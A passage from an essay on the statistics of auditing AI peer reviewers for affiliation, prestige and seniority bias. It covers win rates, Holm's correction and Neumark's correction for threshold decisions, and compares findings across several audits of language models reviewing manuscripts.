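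7 × 0.80 + 8 × 0.20 = 7.20.

If the probabilities under cue b are 0.82 and 0.18, the expected score is 7.18. The model would usually answer 7 under both cues. An auditor would need about 3,000 reviews per cue to reduce the standard error for this paper's gap to 0.01, half the gap. If the provider reports the probabilities, the auditor can calculate both expected scores from two requests.

That works only if the model answers immediately. If the model reasons first, its reasoning varies between runs and changes the probabilities, so the auditor still has to average over several runs. Reading the probabilities also doesn't reduce *t*.

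If a provider doesn't report probabilities, the auditor can ask for a finer-grained answer than a rating. Guo also asked the models to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions, and tested the answers on ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions. He calculated how often each model placed an accepted paper above a rejected one, with 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol's result rose from 49 percent with ratings to 66 percent with percentiles, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 51 to 72 percent. An affiliation could change a percentile without changing the rating, although none of Guo's tests varied the author.

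Researchers often summarise expected scores as a win rate, the share of manuscripts with a higher expected score under one cue than under the other. Expected scores rarely tie, so even a tiny difference counts as a win. If a Harvard affiliation raised every paper's expected score by 0.02 points, its win rate would be 100 percent. If it instead raised the expected scores of 10 papers in 100 by 1 point and lowered the other 90 by 0.01, its win rate would be only 10 percent, but the average gap in its favour would be 0.09 points, more than four times the gap in the first case.

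Real win rates can differ just as much, even when the average penalties are almost equal. In Leysen and colleagues' study, a statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments lowered Jev's expected rating for 144 of 150 papers, by an average of 0.44 points. When Gemini 4 Argon gave a rating alone, the same statement lowered its ratings by an average of 0.48 points, but only 44 papers' ratings fell, while 8 rose and the rest stayed the same. Jev's most likely rating, which is what a review form would record, fell by only 0.11 points.

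A win rate also cannot exceed 100 percent. A statement that AI had done all the work lowered Jev's expected rating by 2.68 points, about six times as much as the agent statement. The share of papers marked down was already 96 percent with the agent statement, so it could hardly rise to reflect the larger effect.

A win rate shows how consistent the direction of the gap is, which an average can't. It is best to report both, along with the estimate of *t*.

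### Testing several gaps at once

An audit of four models, with one gap each for affiliation, gender and country, involves 12 tests. Even if the models had no bias, 12 independent tests at the 5 percent level would have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Holm's method keeps that chance at or below 5 percent. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

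The table shows this for four invented p-values.

| p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Significant |
| 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | Not significant, stop |
| 0.040 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | Not significant |

The last p-value is below its own threshold but doesn't count as significant, because the procedure has already stopped. Without a correction, all four would be significant. With the simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/4, only the first would be significant.

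To see why the method works, suppose *k* of the gaps are really zero. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least *k* tests remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*k*. The chance that any of the *k* p-values is that low is at most *k* × 0.05/*k*, or 5 percent. This holds even if the tests are correlated, as they will be when every model reviews the same papers.

The auditor has to decide which tests to group together. Leysen and colleagues applied the method separately to each of eight comparisons, such as the agent statement against no AI use, and each comparison included all reviewers and settings. Their 5 percent limit therefore applies to each comparison. If the eight were independent and no statement had any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 34 percent. Auditors should fix the groups before they see the data, because smaller groups make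 it easier to reach significance.

Searching for the papers with the largest gaps is also a form of multiple testing. With 100 papers, 10 reviews per cue and *s* = 0.6, noise alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.67 points in one of the papers. An auditor who wants to present such a paper as an example of bias should first collect new reviews of it and report the gap from those.

Holm's method corrects for the number of hypotheses, but it can't fix a standard error that is too small. After Popov applied it, Gemini's gap between Chen and Sergey still had a p-value of 0.003, but the correction didn't account for his having only four texts.

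## Acceptance thresholds and the Heckman–Siegelman critique

In 1993, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that an auditor who estimates a gap precisely can still find discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists, even if the applications match perfectly and employers expect both groups to be equally good on average. This can happen when the outcome is a yes-or-no decision and employers believe that one group varies more in qualities the application doesn't show.

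Heckman and Siegelman made the argument while reassessing in-person audits. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, summarised 583 paired tests of Black and White applicants in Chicago, Washington and Denver. Both applicants got the same result in 476 tests, and Heckman saw little evidence of discrimination. But in 391 of those 476, neither applicant got the job, which can't reveal a preference. Only the White applicant got the job in 72 tests, and only the Black applicant did in 35. Heckman's more lasting point is that even a difference like this could arise without discrimination.

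### How matched applications can mislead

Suppose a reviewer accepts a paper when its quality seems high enough. Let *x* be its visible quality, which the reviewer can judge from the text, and *u* its unseen quality, which the reviewer has to guess. The reviewer accepts if *x* + *u* is greater than *c*, the acceptance threshold. If *u* follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, then

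acceptance rate = Φ((*x* − *c*)/*σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

Suppose two groups of authors have equally good papers. The reviewer applies the same threshold to both, and *u* averages zero in both, but *σ* is 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B.

| *x* − *c* | Group A accepted | Group B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 36.9% |
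| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| +0.5 | 69.1% | 63.1% |
| +1.5 | 93.3% | 84.1% |

A paper below the threshold is accepted only if the reviewer's guess about *u* is very favourable, and a paper above it is rejected only if the guess is very unfavourable. Both kinds of guess are more common for group B, so an auditor who used weak papers would report a bias towards group B, and one who used strong papers would report a bias against it. The sign of the gap depends only on how strong the papers are, which, as Heckman notes, audits rarely report.

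Unequal variation can also hide bias. Suppose the reviewer holds group B to a threshold 0.25 higher. At *x* − *c* = −0.5, group B's acceptance rate becomes Φ(−0.75/1.5), or 30.9 percent, the same as group A's, so the audit would find no gap. With slightly weaker papers, it would find a gap in favour of group B, which the reviewer treats worse.

These examples use a large difference in *σ*. If *σ* were 1.1 for group B instead of 1.5, the false gap at −0.5 would be 1.6 percentage points. That is still large compared with the 0.2-point gap in shortlisting that Vohra and Ravikiran found for Black job candidates.

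An applicant whom employers reject for belonging to a less predictable group has still lost out because of the group, but Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), gives two reasons for separating the resulting gap from other discrimination. First, he knows of no legal literature that treats assumptions about a group's variance as discriminatory. Second, the gap depends on the researcher's choice of a narrow range of quality, so it may not carry over to real applicants, whose quality varies much more. The second reason seems stronger. But if most of a journal's real submissions were just below the threshold, the gap at −0.5 would affect actual authors.

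### Neumark's correction

If all the papers are of the same quality, an auditor sees only one acceptance rate per group and can't tell a penalty from a difference in *σ*. Neumark solves this by varying quality as well as the cue. The table adds a penalty to the earlier example and gives, in brackets, the value of *z* for which Φ(*z*) equals each acceptance rate.

| | Weaker papers (*x* − *c* = −0.5) | Stronger papers (*x* − *c* = +0.5) |
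|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30.9% (−0.50) | 69.1% (+0.50) |
| Group B, no penalty | 36.9% (−0.33) | 63.1% (+0.33) |
| Group B, penalty of 0.25 | 30.9% (−0.50) | 56.6% (+0.17) |

The correction has three steps.

1. Measure how much the improvement in quality raises *z* in each group. It raises *z* by 1 in group A and by 0.67 in group B, with or without the penalty.
2. Divide the first figure by the second. If the improvement counts equally for both groups, group B's smaller response must come from a larger *σ*, and the ratio of the two standard deviations is 1/0.67 = 1.5.
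3. Multiply group B's *z* values by 1.5 to put both groups on the same scale, then compare them. Without the penalty they become −0.5 and +0.5, the same as group A's. With it they become −0.75 and +0.25, which are both 0.25 too low, so the calculation recovers the penalty.

In practice, researchers do all this at once with a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows *σ* to differ between groups. The model can include many characteristics, such as experience and qualifications, as long as some of them affect the decision.

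The method assumes that the reviewer applies a threshold, that *u* follows a known type of distribution such as the normal, and that quality counts equally for both groups. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that better credentials helped applicants with White names more than those with Black names. Employers may have had more varied expectations of Black applicants, as the correction assumes, or they may have given Black applicants less credit for the same credentials, which would itself be discrimination.

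A researcher who varies several characteristics can partly test this. If only *σ* differs, the effect of every characteristic should be smaller by the same factor in the group with the larger *σ*. That pattern would break if an employer discounted only Black applicants' degrees, but it would still hold if the employer discounted all their credentials equally.

Neumark also tested the method on simulated data, where it removed the bias when the assumptions held. In one example, he made quality count unequally for the two groups. The method still found no discrimination when there was none. When there was some, it got the direction right but the size wrong.

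### What happened to the hiring results

Neumark applied the correction to 4,784 of the applications in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. The racial gap in callbacks was 3.0 percentage points before the correction and between 5.4 and 8.6 points after it, depending on the controls and on whether he included men. He estimated that *σ* was 15 to 37 percent larger for Black applicants. Callback rates were around 8 percent, so most résumés were well below the threshold, where a larger *σ* raises the chance of a callback. The uncorrected gap would therefore have understated the discrimination.

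However, the correction also raised the standard error from about 0.6 points to about 4, and the difference in *σ* was not statistically significant in any version. The larger estimates are therefore weaker evidence of discrimination than the original gap, unless one already believes that *σ* differed.

In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich re-examined ten studies that had enough variation in applicant quality for the correction, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's. The six labour-market studies provided 13 estimates, all of which originally showed discrimination. After the correction, only six of the 13 still did. The table shows some of the estimates as differences in callback rates in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

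| Applicants | Before | After | Ratio of *σ* to comparison group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern, Sweden | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Indian, Canada | −5.6 (0.7) | −10.1 (4.1) | 1.26 |
| Pakistani, Canada | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Turkish, Belgium | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Malay, compared with Chinese, Malaysia | −15.2 (1.8) | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |

The count of six out of 13 makes the original findings look more fragile than they are. Of the seven estimates that stopped showing discrimination, four changed sign and one roughly halved. The other two, for Pakistani and Greek applicants in Canada, were at least as large as before but had much larger standard errors. The Malaysian result is also hard to believe, since it implies that employers thought the unseen quality of Chinese applicants varied about nine times as much as that of Malay applicants. Neumark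 and Rich point out that other findings from that study don't fit that explanation neatly either.

All seven estimates from the four housing studies still showed discrimination after the correction. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords have less to guess about than employers, because landlords mainly need to know whether a tenant can pay, while employers have to work with the person they hire.

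### Why scores are safer than decisions

An audit of an AI reviewer can avoid most of the problem by using scores. If a score measures perceived quality, *x* + *u*, then a difference in *σ* does not change its average. A penalty of 0.25 lowers the average by 0.25 whether the papers are weak or strong. Neumark notes that audits of car prices have the same advantage, because a price quote is a number rather than a yes or no.

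The advantage shrinks if the model uses only a few scores. In Guo's study, nearly every review gave a 2 or a 3. For a model like that, a 3 works like an acceptance, and the average score is 2 plus the share of 3s. With the acceptance rates above, the weaker papers would average 2.31 for group A and 2.37 for group B, even though the reviewer applied the same standard to both. Expected scores would have the same problem, because they would equal 2 plus the probability of a 3. A finer scale would help if the model used it.

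Auditors can also turn scores into decisions by choosing a threshold themselves. Macharla Vasu and colleagues based each model's threshold on its ratings of papers with no author line and on ICLR 2025's acceptance rate of 31.7 percent. They counted how many decisions changed when an author line was added. For one small model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, a weaker affiliation turned 23 percent of acceptances into rejections, but a stronger affiliation also turned 19 percent into rejections. Most of these changes therefore came from chance or from the presence of any author line, and the effect of prestige is closer to the 4-point difference.

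The results also depend on where the threshold is set. Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe theirs as the 31.7th percentile of the ratings, which would accept about two-thirds of the papers. To accept 31.7 percent, they would have needed the 68.3rd percentile. If they applied the threshold as described, the papers whose decisions changed were weaker than those near the conference's real borderline. An auditor who has the scores can report results for several thresholds instead of relying on one.

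### What a model has to guess

A manuscript contains the work itself, so it should leave a reviewer with less to guess than a résumé leaves an employer. But the reviewer still can't tell from the text alone whether the authors recorded their data honestly or left out failed experiments.

AI reviewers sometimes use an author's affiliation to guess at what the paper leaves out. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' audit, the open model QwQ-32B wrote of an MIT author that "maybe the work is more likely to be rigorous". This is a guess about the average of *u*, so it should affect average scores, and an audit of scores can detect it.

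A difference in *σ* would mean that the guesses vary more under one affiliation than under another. This could happen if a university rarely appears in the training data. A model's guesses about the quality of work from Gondar might range from good to poor across reviews, while its guesses about work from MIT stay much the same.

Unseen quality can also include features of the text that the model doesn't reliably detect. It may detect an error in a long proof in one run and miss it in another. An auditor with repeated reviews can check whether this variation differs between the cues.

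Repeated runs don't capture all of *σ*, however. Neumark points out that an employer who sees only *x* should treat identical applications identically, so his model needs another source of variation, such as differences between employers. An audit of a single model has only one evaluator, so the variation has to come from randomness in the model's answers or from differences between manuscripts. Macharla Vasu and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, which removes most of the randomness and leaves mainly the differences between manuscripts.

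Comparisons with the blind condition need particular care because a model's assumptions about an author probably vary more when the author is unnamed. Adding any name could therefore reduce *σ*, which would raise the acceptance rate for strong papers and lower the rate for weak ones, even if the model did not favor the named author. This is another reason to compare two named versions, preferably with universities well represented in the model's training data.

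### Choosing papers of different quality

An auditor who wants to study decisions therefore needs papers of varying quality. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, for example, used six accepted and six rejected papers from each of 21 subfields at ICLR 2025. In six of the nine models they tested, the stronger affiliations' lead in whole-number ratings was one to three percentage points larger for the rejected papers than for the accepted ones. Affiliation may matter more for weak papers, or more of the rejected papers may have been close to the point where a model switches from one whole number to the next.

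Journal rank gives a finer measure. Pataranutaporn and colleagues took ten papers from each of 100 ranked economics journals and found that scores fell roughly linearly from the top journals to the bottom. All four models distinguished the tiers, though Llama 3.3 separated them least.

The correction works only if the reviewer responds to quality. Alharbi's two models gave almost the same average score to weak and strong papers. For such reviewers, the second step of the correction would divide one number close to zero by another and give a meaningless result.

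Accepted and rejected papers also differ in topic, style and authorship. The auditor can avoid these differences by planting errors in a copy of a manuscript and comparing it with the original. The error might be a wrong sign in a proof, a missing control group or a conclusion that the data don't support. The auditor should first check that each error lowers the acceptance rate of the blind version, since an error that the model misses doesn't change *x*.

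An audit that uses several types of error can also test whether quality counts equally under both cues. For example, a model might penalize a wrong sign less when the author is at MIT. That would violate the correction's main assumption, but it would also be a bias worth reporting.

An auditor can change the instructions to a model, whereas a researcher can't change an employer's standards. Only the difference between *x* and *c* matters in the threshold formula, so telling the model to accept fewer papers should have the same effect as giving it weaker ones. But the instruction may change more than the threshold. Planted errors therefore seem the better choice, with a stricter prompt as an easy second check.

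Once the papers vary in quality, the auditor can plot the acceptance rate against quality for each cue. If only *σ* differs, the two curves cross where both equal 50 percent, as in the first table. If there is also a penalty, they cross at a different acceptance rate. If there is only a penalty, they don't cross.

### Published papers and the margin

Another of Heckman's criticisms applies even if *σ* is the same for both groups. Audits measure how the average firm behaves, but discrimination in a market depends on the marginal firm. If the firms that treat Black workers fairly can employ all those looking for work, the prejudices of the other firms may have little effect on Black workers' wages. Authors can likewise send a rejected paper to another journal, but that offers less protection if the other journal uses the same AI model.

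The average paper can be misleading in the same way. Suppose that in the threshold model *σ* is 1 and an affiliation lowers perceived quality by 0.1. This reduces the acceptance rate from 50.0 to 46.0 percent for a paper at the threshold, but only from 93.3 to 91.9 percent for a paper 1.5 above it, about a third as much.

Audits of published papers mostly study the second situation. In Howell and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini recommended rejection only 6.7 percent of the time, which corresponds to papers 1.5 above the threshold if they were all equally strong. Pataranutaporn and colleagues covered a much wider range of journals, but even their weakest human-written papers had been published, whereas a selective journal rejects most of its submissions.

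Howell and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the prestige penalty to persist and plausibly widen for unpublished or borderline papers. The threshold model supports that expectation if a low-prestige affiliation lowers perceived quality. If the affiliation only makes the AI reviewer's estimates of quality more variable, the gap in decisions would shrink as papers approached the threshold and reverse below it. The lower scores they found for low-prestige affiliations suggest that at least part of the effect is a true penalty, but the ten published papers in their study can't show how the two effects would combine for a typical submission.

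To study borderline papers, an auditor could have the model repeatedly review blind versions of unpublished submissions and keep those it accepts between, say, 30 and 70 percent of the time. The main audit would use new reviews, and its results would apply only to borderline papers. To estimate the effect on all of a journal's decisions, the auditor would need to measure the gap at each level of quality and weight it by the share of submissions at that level.

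## What audits have found on affiliation

Most audits of AI reviewers have found that a paper scores slightly higher when it appears to come from a prestigious university. Two audits reported no effect, though their figures also lean toward prestigious universities. A famous name, a senior position or a long publication record tends to raise scores more than a prestigious university does.

### The effect on scores

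Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked four models to act as referees for a top-five economics journal and rate 330 papers from 1 (definite rejection) to 6 (accept as is). Each paper had 27 versions: 20 with an author's name, six with a university and one blind. Each model rated every version once, for a total of 8,910 ratings per model. The table shows how much adding a university changed the average rating from the blind version's. The third elite university is the London School of Economics, and the other three are Cape Town, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Chulalongkorn in Thailand.

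| Model | MIT | Harvard | Average of three elite | Average of three others | Elite minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.22 | +0.24 | +0.20 | +0.04 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.10 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

All four models rated papers from MIT and Harvard above the blind versions, although Claude's increase for Harvard was significant only at the 10 percent level. GPT-4o-mini looks much more biased than Claude when named versions are compared with the blind version. The two models are closer when universities are compared with each other, because Claude marked down the less recognised universities while GPT-4o-mini rated almost every named version slightly higher.

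Howell and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4o-mini in a narrower comparison of two famous American universities with two little-known ones in the same states. They collected 402,500 responses, but on only ten papers. A low-prestige affiliation lowered the model's quality score by 1.0 percent when it acted as editor and 0.6 percent when it acted as reviewer. For a paper scoring 80 out of 100, those drops are about 0.8 and 0.45 points.

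The editor's penalty was 0.5 percent in the physical sciences, 1.1 percent in biology and 1.7 percent in the social sciences, and all three estimates remained significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests. If the penalty were mainly about whether a small college could afford the research, it would probably be largest in biology. But each field had only three or four papers, so the differences between fields may just be differences between papers. The standard errors also account only for variation between author names, so they overstate the certainty of an overall estimate based on ten papers and four universities.

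GPT-4o-mini seems to rate papers higher when they list any author at all. The estimates imply that a paper from a low-prestige university still scored slightly higher than the same paper with no author listed. In the economics audit, randomly generated names raised this model's ratings by 0.09 to 0.10 points.

The audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues covered the most models, with nine. The researchers attributed each of 252 machine learning papers to eight stronger and eight weaker institutions, with a male and a female author name at each, so each model produced 8,064 reviews. They then compared every version of a paper attributed to a stronger institution with every version attributed to a weaker one. For papers accepted at the ICLR 2025 conference, the table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each side scored higher, using both final scores (whole numbers from 1 to 10) and expected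 scores.

| Model | Final: stronger higher | Final: weaker higher | Final: tie | Expected: stronger higher | Expected: weaker higher | Expected: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 94.2 | 68.6 | 26.6 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 | 9.5 | 76.9 | 52.8 | 44.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | 2.0 | 95.5 | 52.1 | 35.4 | 12.5 |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 | 5.5 | 80.5 | 65.3 | 29.8 | 4.9 |
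| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 | 9.4 | 77.8 | 53.0 | 44.1 | 2.9 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 | 9.8 | 67.5 | 49.8 | 29.6 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 | 1.1 | 97.2 | 56.8 | 27.7 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 | 7.4 | 67.4 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 | 6.2 | 78.5 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Every model favoured the stronger institutions on both measures, and the pattern was the same for the rejected papers. The result also holds when each paper counts only once. Among papers where the two groups of institutions got different results, the stronger group did better 64.5 to 94.2 percent of the time, depending on the model.

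The gaps in final scores are small. Assuming nearly all the differences were one point, the average gap across accepted and rejected papers ranged from about 0.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.19 for Gemini.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues take the contrast between final and expected scores as a sign that safety training hides a bias that remains inside the model. But rounding would produce the same contrast, because a small shift in the probabilities rarely changes which whole number is most likely. Ministral's 68.6 percent is a win rate, so it doesn't show how large the shift was.

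Averaged over the models, the stronger institutions led in all 21 subfields, by 1.4 percentage points in neuroscience and cognitive science and by 5.5 to 9.6 points in the rest. Each subfield had 12 papers, so much of the variation between subfields could be chance.

### The effect on decisions

The evidence that affiliation changes decisions is weaker. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite the 2025 version of Howell and colleagues' audit as finding that papers with low-prestige affiliations face a higher risk of rejection. In the August 2026 revision, Howell and colleagues describe most of their effects on rejection as fragile and emphasize quality scores instead.

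In the revised results, GPT-4o-mini recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more often for low-prestige affiliations (p = 0.045). Prestige was tested on five outcomes, and this was the third-smallest of the five p-values. Under Holm's method, it would have to be below 0.017 (0.05/3) to be significant. The difference was 1.6 points for the three biology papers (p = 0.062) and close to zero in the other fields.

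The abstract gives more prominence to a different result, that naming the author reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 points, or about a quarter. This comparison depends on only 500 blind reviews, of which 41 (8.2 percent) recommended rejection. The overall rate of 6.7 percent would give 33 or 34, and chance alone typically moves such a count by about five, so this is weak evidence that naming the author matters. The published standard error of 0.35 points seems too small, since the noise in 500 reviews alone would make it about 1 point. This is probably because the researchers clustered the errors by author name, which puts all the blind reviews in a single cluster.

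An older study, published by von Wedel and colleagues in 2024, also found a small difference. They combined 30 abstracts with 30 affiliations, and GPT-3.5 accepted abstracts with higher-tier affiliations 1.7 percentage points more often, according to Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*.

Larger differences appear when the auditor sets an acceptance threshold close to many papers' scores. In the audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, adding a weaker affiliation turned 17.5 percent of Gemini's acceptances into rejections, compared with 10.3 percent for a stronger one. Adding a stronger affiliation turned 16.7 percent of rejections into acceptances, compared with 10.3 percent for a weaker one. The difference was therefore 6 to 7 percentage points in each direction.

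### Fame, seniority and publication record

In the economics audit, GPT-4o-mini rated papers 0.39 points higher when they appeared under the names of the top five male economists than when they were anonymous. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that this exceeds the 0.30-point difference between papers from journals ranked 1 to 25 and those from journals ranked 51 to 75. The increase was 0.40 points for Gemma and 0.23 for Llama, but 0.03 for Claude. GPT-4o-mini, Gemma and Llama also rated papers higher under the names of the top five women, though the increase was smaller than for the men.

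Random names are a better baseline because they separate the effect of fame from the effect of having any name. Averaged over men and women, famous economists scored 0.35 points higher than random names with Gemma, 0.25 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.17 with Llama and 0.06 with Claude. For every model except Claude, this gap is larger than the one between elite and other universities.

This comparison can't separate being famous from being an economist, but an earlier version of the study compared papers under prominent economists' names with papers under lesser-known ones. Across 27,090 evaluations, a single model rated the papers under prominent names significantly higher, so fame itself seems to have mattered.

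Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested status more directly by describing the author as either a senior principal investigator or an undergraduate, and as having either 100 publications in top venues or none. The table shows each higher-status version's lead in final scores, in percentage points. The lead is the share of comparisons in which that version scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower.

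| Model | Stronger over weaker university | Senior researcher over undergraduate | 100 publications over none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 3.4 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 3.7 | 11.5 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| Mistral Small | 9.3 | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 4.2 | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ 32B | 12.6 | 22.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 6.0 | 18.7 |
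| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 18.6 | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9 | 18.3 | 40.9 |

Seniority and publications mattered more than the university in all nine models. According to the study's text, every model favoured the author with 100 publications in at least 20 to 50 percent of comparisons, but the study's figures are lower for some models, averaging 9 percent for Ministral and 12 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

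These cues are also stronger than a university's name. A manuscript doesn't normally state that its author is an undergraduate or has 100 top publications, and both contrasts are extreme. But an AI reviewer that recognises an author or searches the web could learn both facts. An audit that changes only the affiliation would then miss much of the effect of status.

In seven of the nine models, seniority also mattered more at weaker universities. For Mistral Small, the senior researcher's lead was 21 points at the stronger universities and 41 at the weaker ones. A model may rely more on one sign of status when another is missing, so an unknown student at an unknown university could face a larger disadvantage than either effect alone would cause.

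Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, varied the first author's whole career instead of a single fact. They had Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 500 abstracts from five fields on ten criteria, each from 1 to 5. The models saw each abstract with only the first author's name, then with an invented CV that was either impressive or unimpressive. In a separate test, the researchers attributed 1,000 abstracts to well-known scientists, such as Nobel laureates, and compared the scores with those for abstracts without a name.

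Unimpressive CVs had the most consistent effect, lowering scores from every model except Llama 3 8B. Famous names raised scores less consistently, and impressive CVs raised them least consistently. The smallest model was the least affected overall, and Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more susceptible because they contain more information about authors and institutions. But model size didn't predict the affiliation gap well in the nine-model audit, where Llama 3.1 70B had one of the smallest gaps in final scores.

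The selection of abstracts may exaggerate these effects. Many abstracts already had the top score, so the detailed analysis looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. Almost any change to a prompt can move a score, and abstracts chosen for low scores will tend to go up while those chosen for high scores will tend to go down. Running each prompt twice gave identical scores, but that doesn't rule out this effect, because adding a CV changes the prompt. A control condition with an average CV or irrelevant text would show how much of the change comes from the author's status.

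### Two audits that report no effect

Alharbi had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, with and without the figures. He ran each condition three times and concluded that affiliation did not influence the scores, which were on a 10-point scale.

| Model | High prestige | Blind | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.44 | 7.43 | 7.38 |
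| Pixtral-Large | 7.13 | 7.11 | 7.08 |

Both models gave the highest average to the prestigious affiliations and the lowest to the invented, modest-sounding ones. The gaps are 0.06 and 0.05 points, which is within the range for the nine models above. Alharbi gives no confidence interval for them, but the variance formula for repeated reviews allows a rough estimate. With six reviews per paper and affiliation, a standard deviation of 0.5 between repeated reviews and one of 0.15 between papers' true gaps, the standard error would be

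√((0.15² + 2 × 0.5²/6) / 165) ≈ 0.025.

The gaps would then be about twice their standard error, so the audit could barely detect effects of this size. Its results are at least as consistent with a small preference for prestige as with no preference.

Alharbi also tested whether a prestigious affiliation makes AI reviewers miss more errors, by planting 145 errors in 55 of the manuscripts. Compared with blind review, the odds of finding an error were 1.09 times as high with a prestigious affiliation (p = 0.19) and 1.04 times as high with a modest one (p = 0.49). The first p-value implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.96 to 1.24, so a prestigious affiliation is unlikely to greatly reduce the odds of finding an error. But the models found only 12 percent of the errors with an ordinary prompt, so their detection rate had little room to fall.

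The other audit without a reported effect is the transplantation study by Shen and colleagues. They gave five open models 200 published papers and had each model predict the prestige quartile of the journal each paper came from. Each model did this three times, with no affiliation, a high-tier affiliation and a low-tier affiliation. The table shows how many of the 200 papers each model placed in the top two quartiles, with the p-value of the study's test for any effect of affiliation.

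| Model | High tier | Low tier | No affiliation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 187 | 185 | 185 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 167 | 163 | 155 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 24 | 24 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 84 | 82 | 76 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71 | 61 | 57 | 0.054 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the models showed affiliation bias, but all five placed between 2 and 10 more papers in the top half under the high-tier affiliation than under the low-tier one. Most of these differences are tiny, and they aren't independent because the models read the same papers. But the study used a chi-square test, which treats the three conditions as if they contained different papers and ignores the order of the quartiles. A test that compared each paper with itself would have been more likely to detect a small effect.

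The contrast between the affiliations may also have been weak. The researchers used a ranking by citations that put the National Institutes of Health first and the Walter Reed Army Institute last, but Walter Reed is a well-known centre of medical research, and a model may not treat it as obscure. The models also assessed quality poorly, choosing the correct quartile at most 35 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

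### Why the results differ

The score gaps between high- and low-prestige affiliations differ less in size across the audits than the audits' conclusions suggest. The table puts these gaps on a common scale by dividing each by the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. The calculations use an assumed typical score of 80 for the audit of GPT-4o-mini by Howell and colleagues, and assumed one-point differences for the nine-model audit. A positive gap favours high-prestige affiliations.

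| Audit | Models | Gap | Scale | Percent of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 4 | 0.09 to 0.16 | 1 to 6 | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | 9 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| Howell and colleagues | 1 | 0.45 and 0.8 | 1 to 100 | 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Alharbi | 2 | 0.05 and 0.06 | 1 to 10 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| Shen and colleagues | 5 | −0.005 to 0.045 | 4 quartiles | −0.2 to 1.5 |

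Differences between models explain part of the variation. In the nine-model audit, Gemini's gap was about 14 times that of Llama 3.1 8B on the same papers with the same universities. But GPT-4o-mini's gap also varied across three audits. It was 3.3 percent of the scale in economics, 1.0 percent in machine learning and 0.5 to 0.8 percent on the *PNAS* papers. OpenAI had released only one version of the model when Howell and colleagues ran their audit, so the difference probably comes from the papers, universities and prompts rather than an update.

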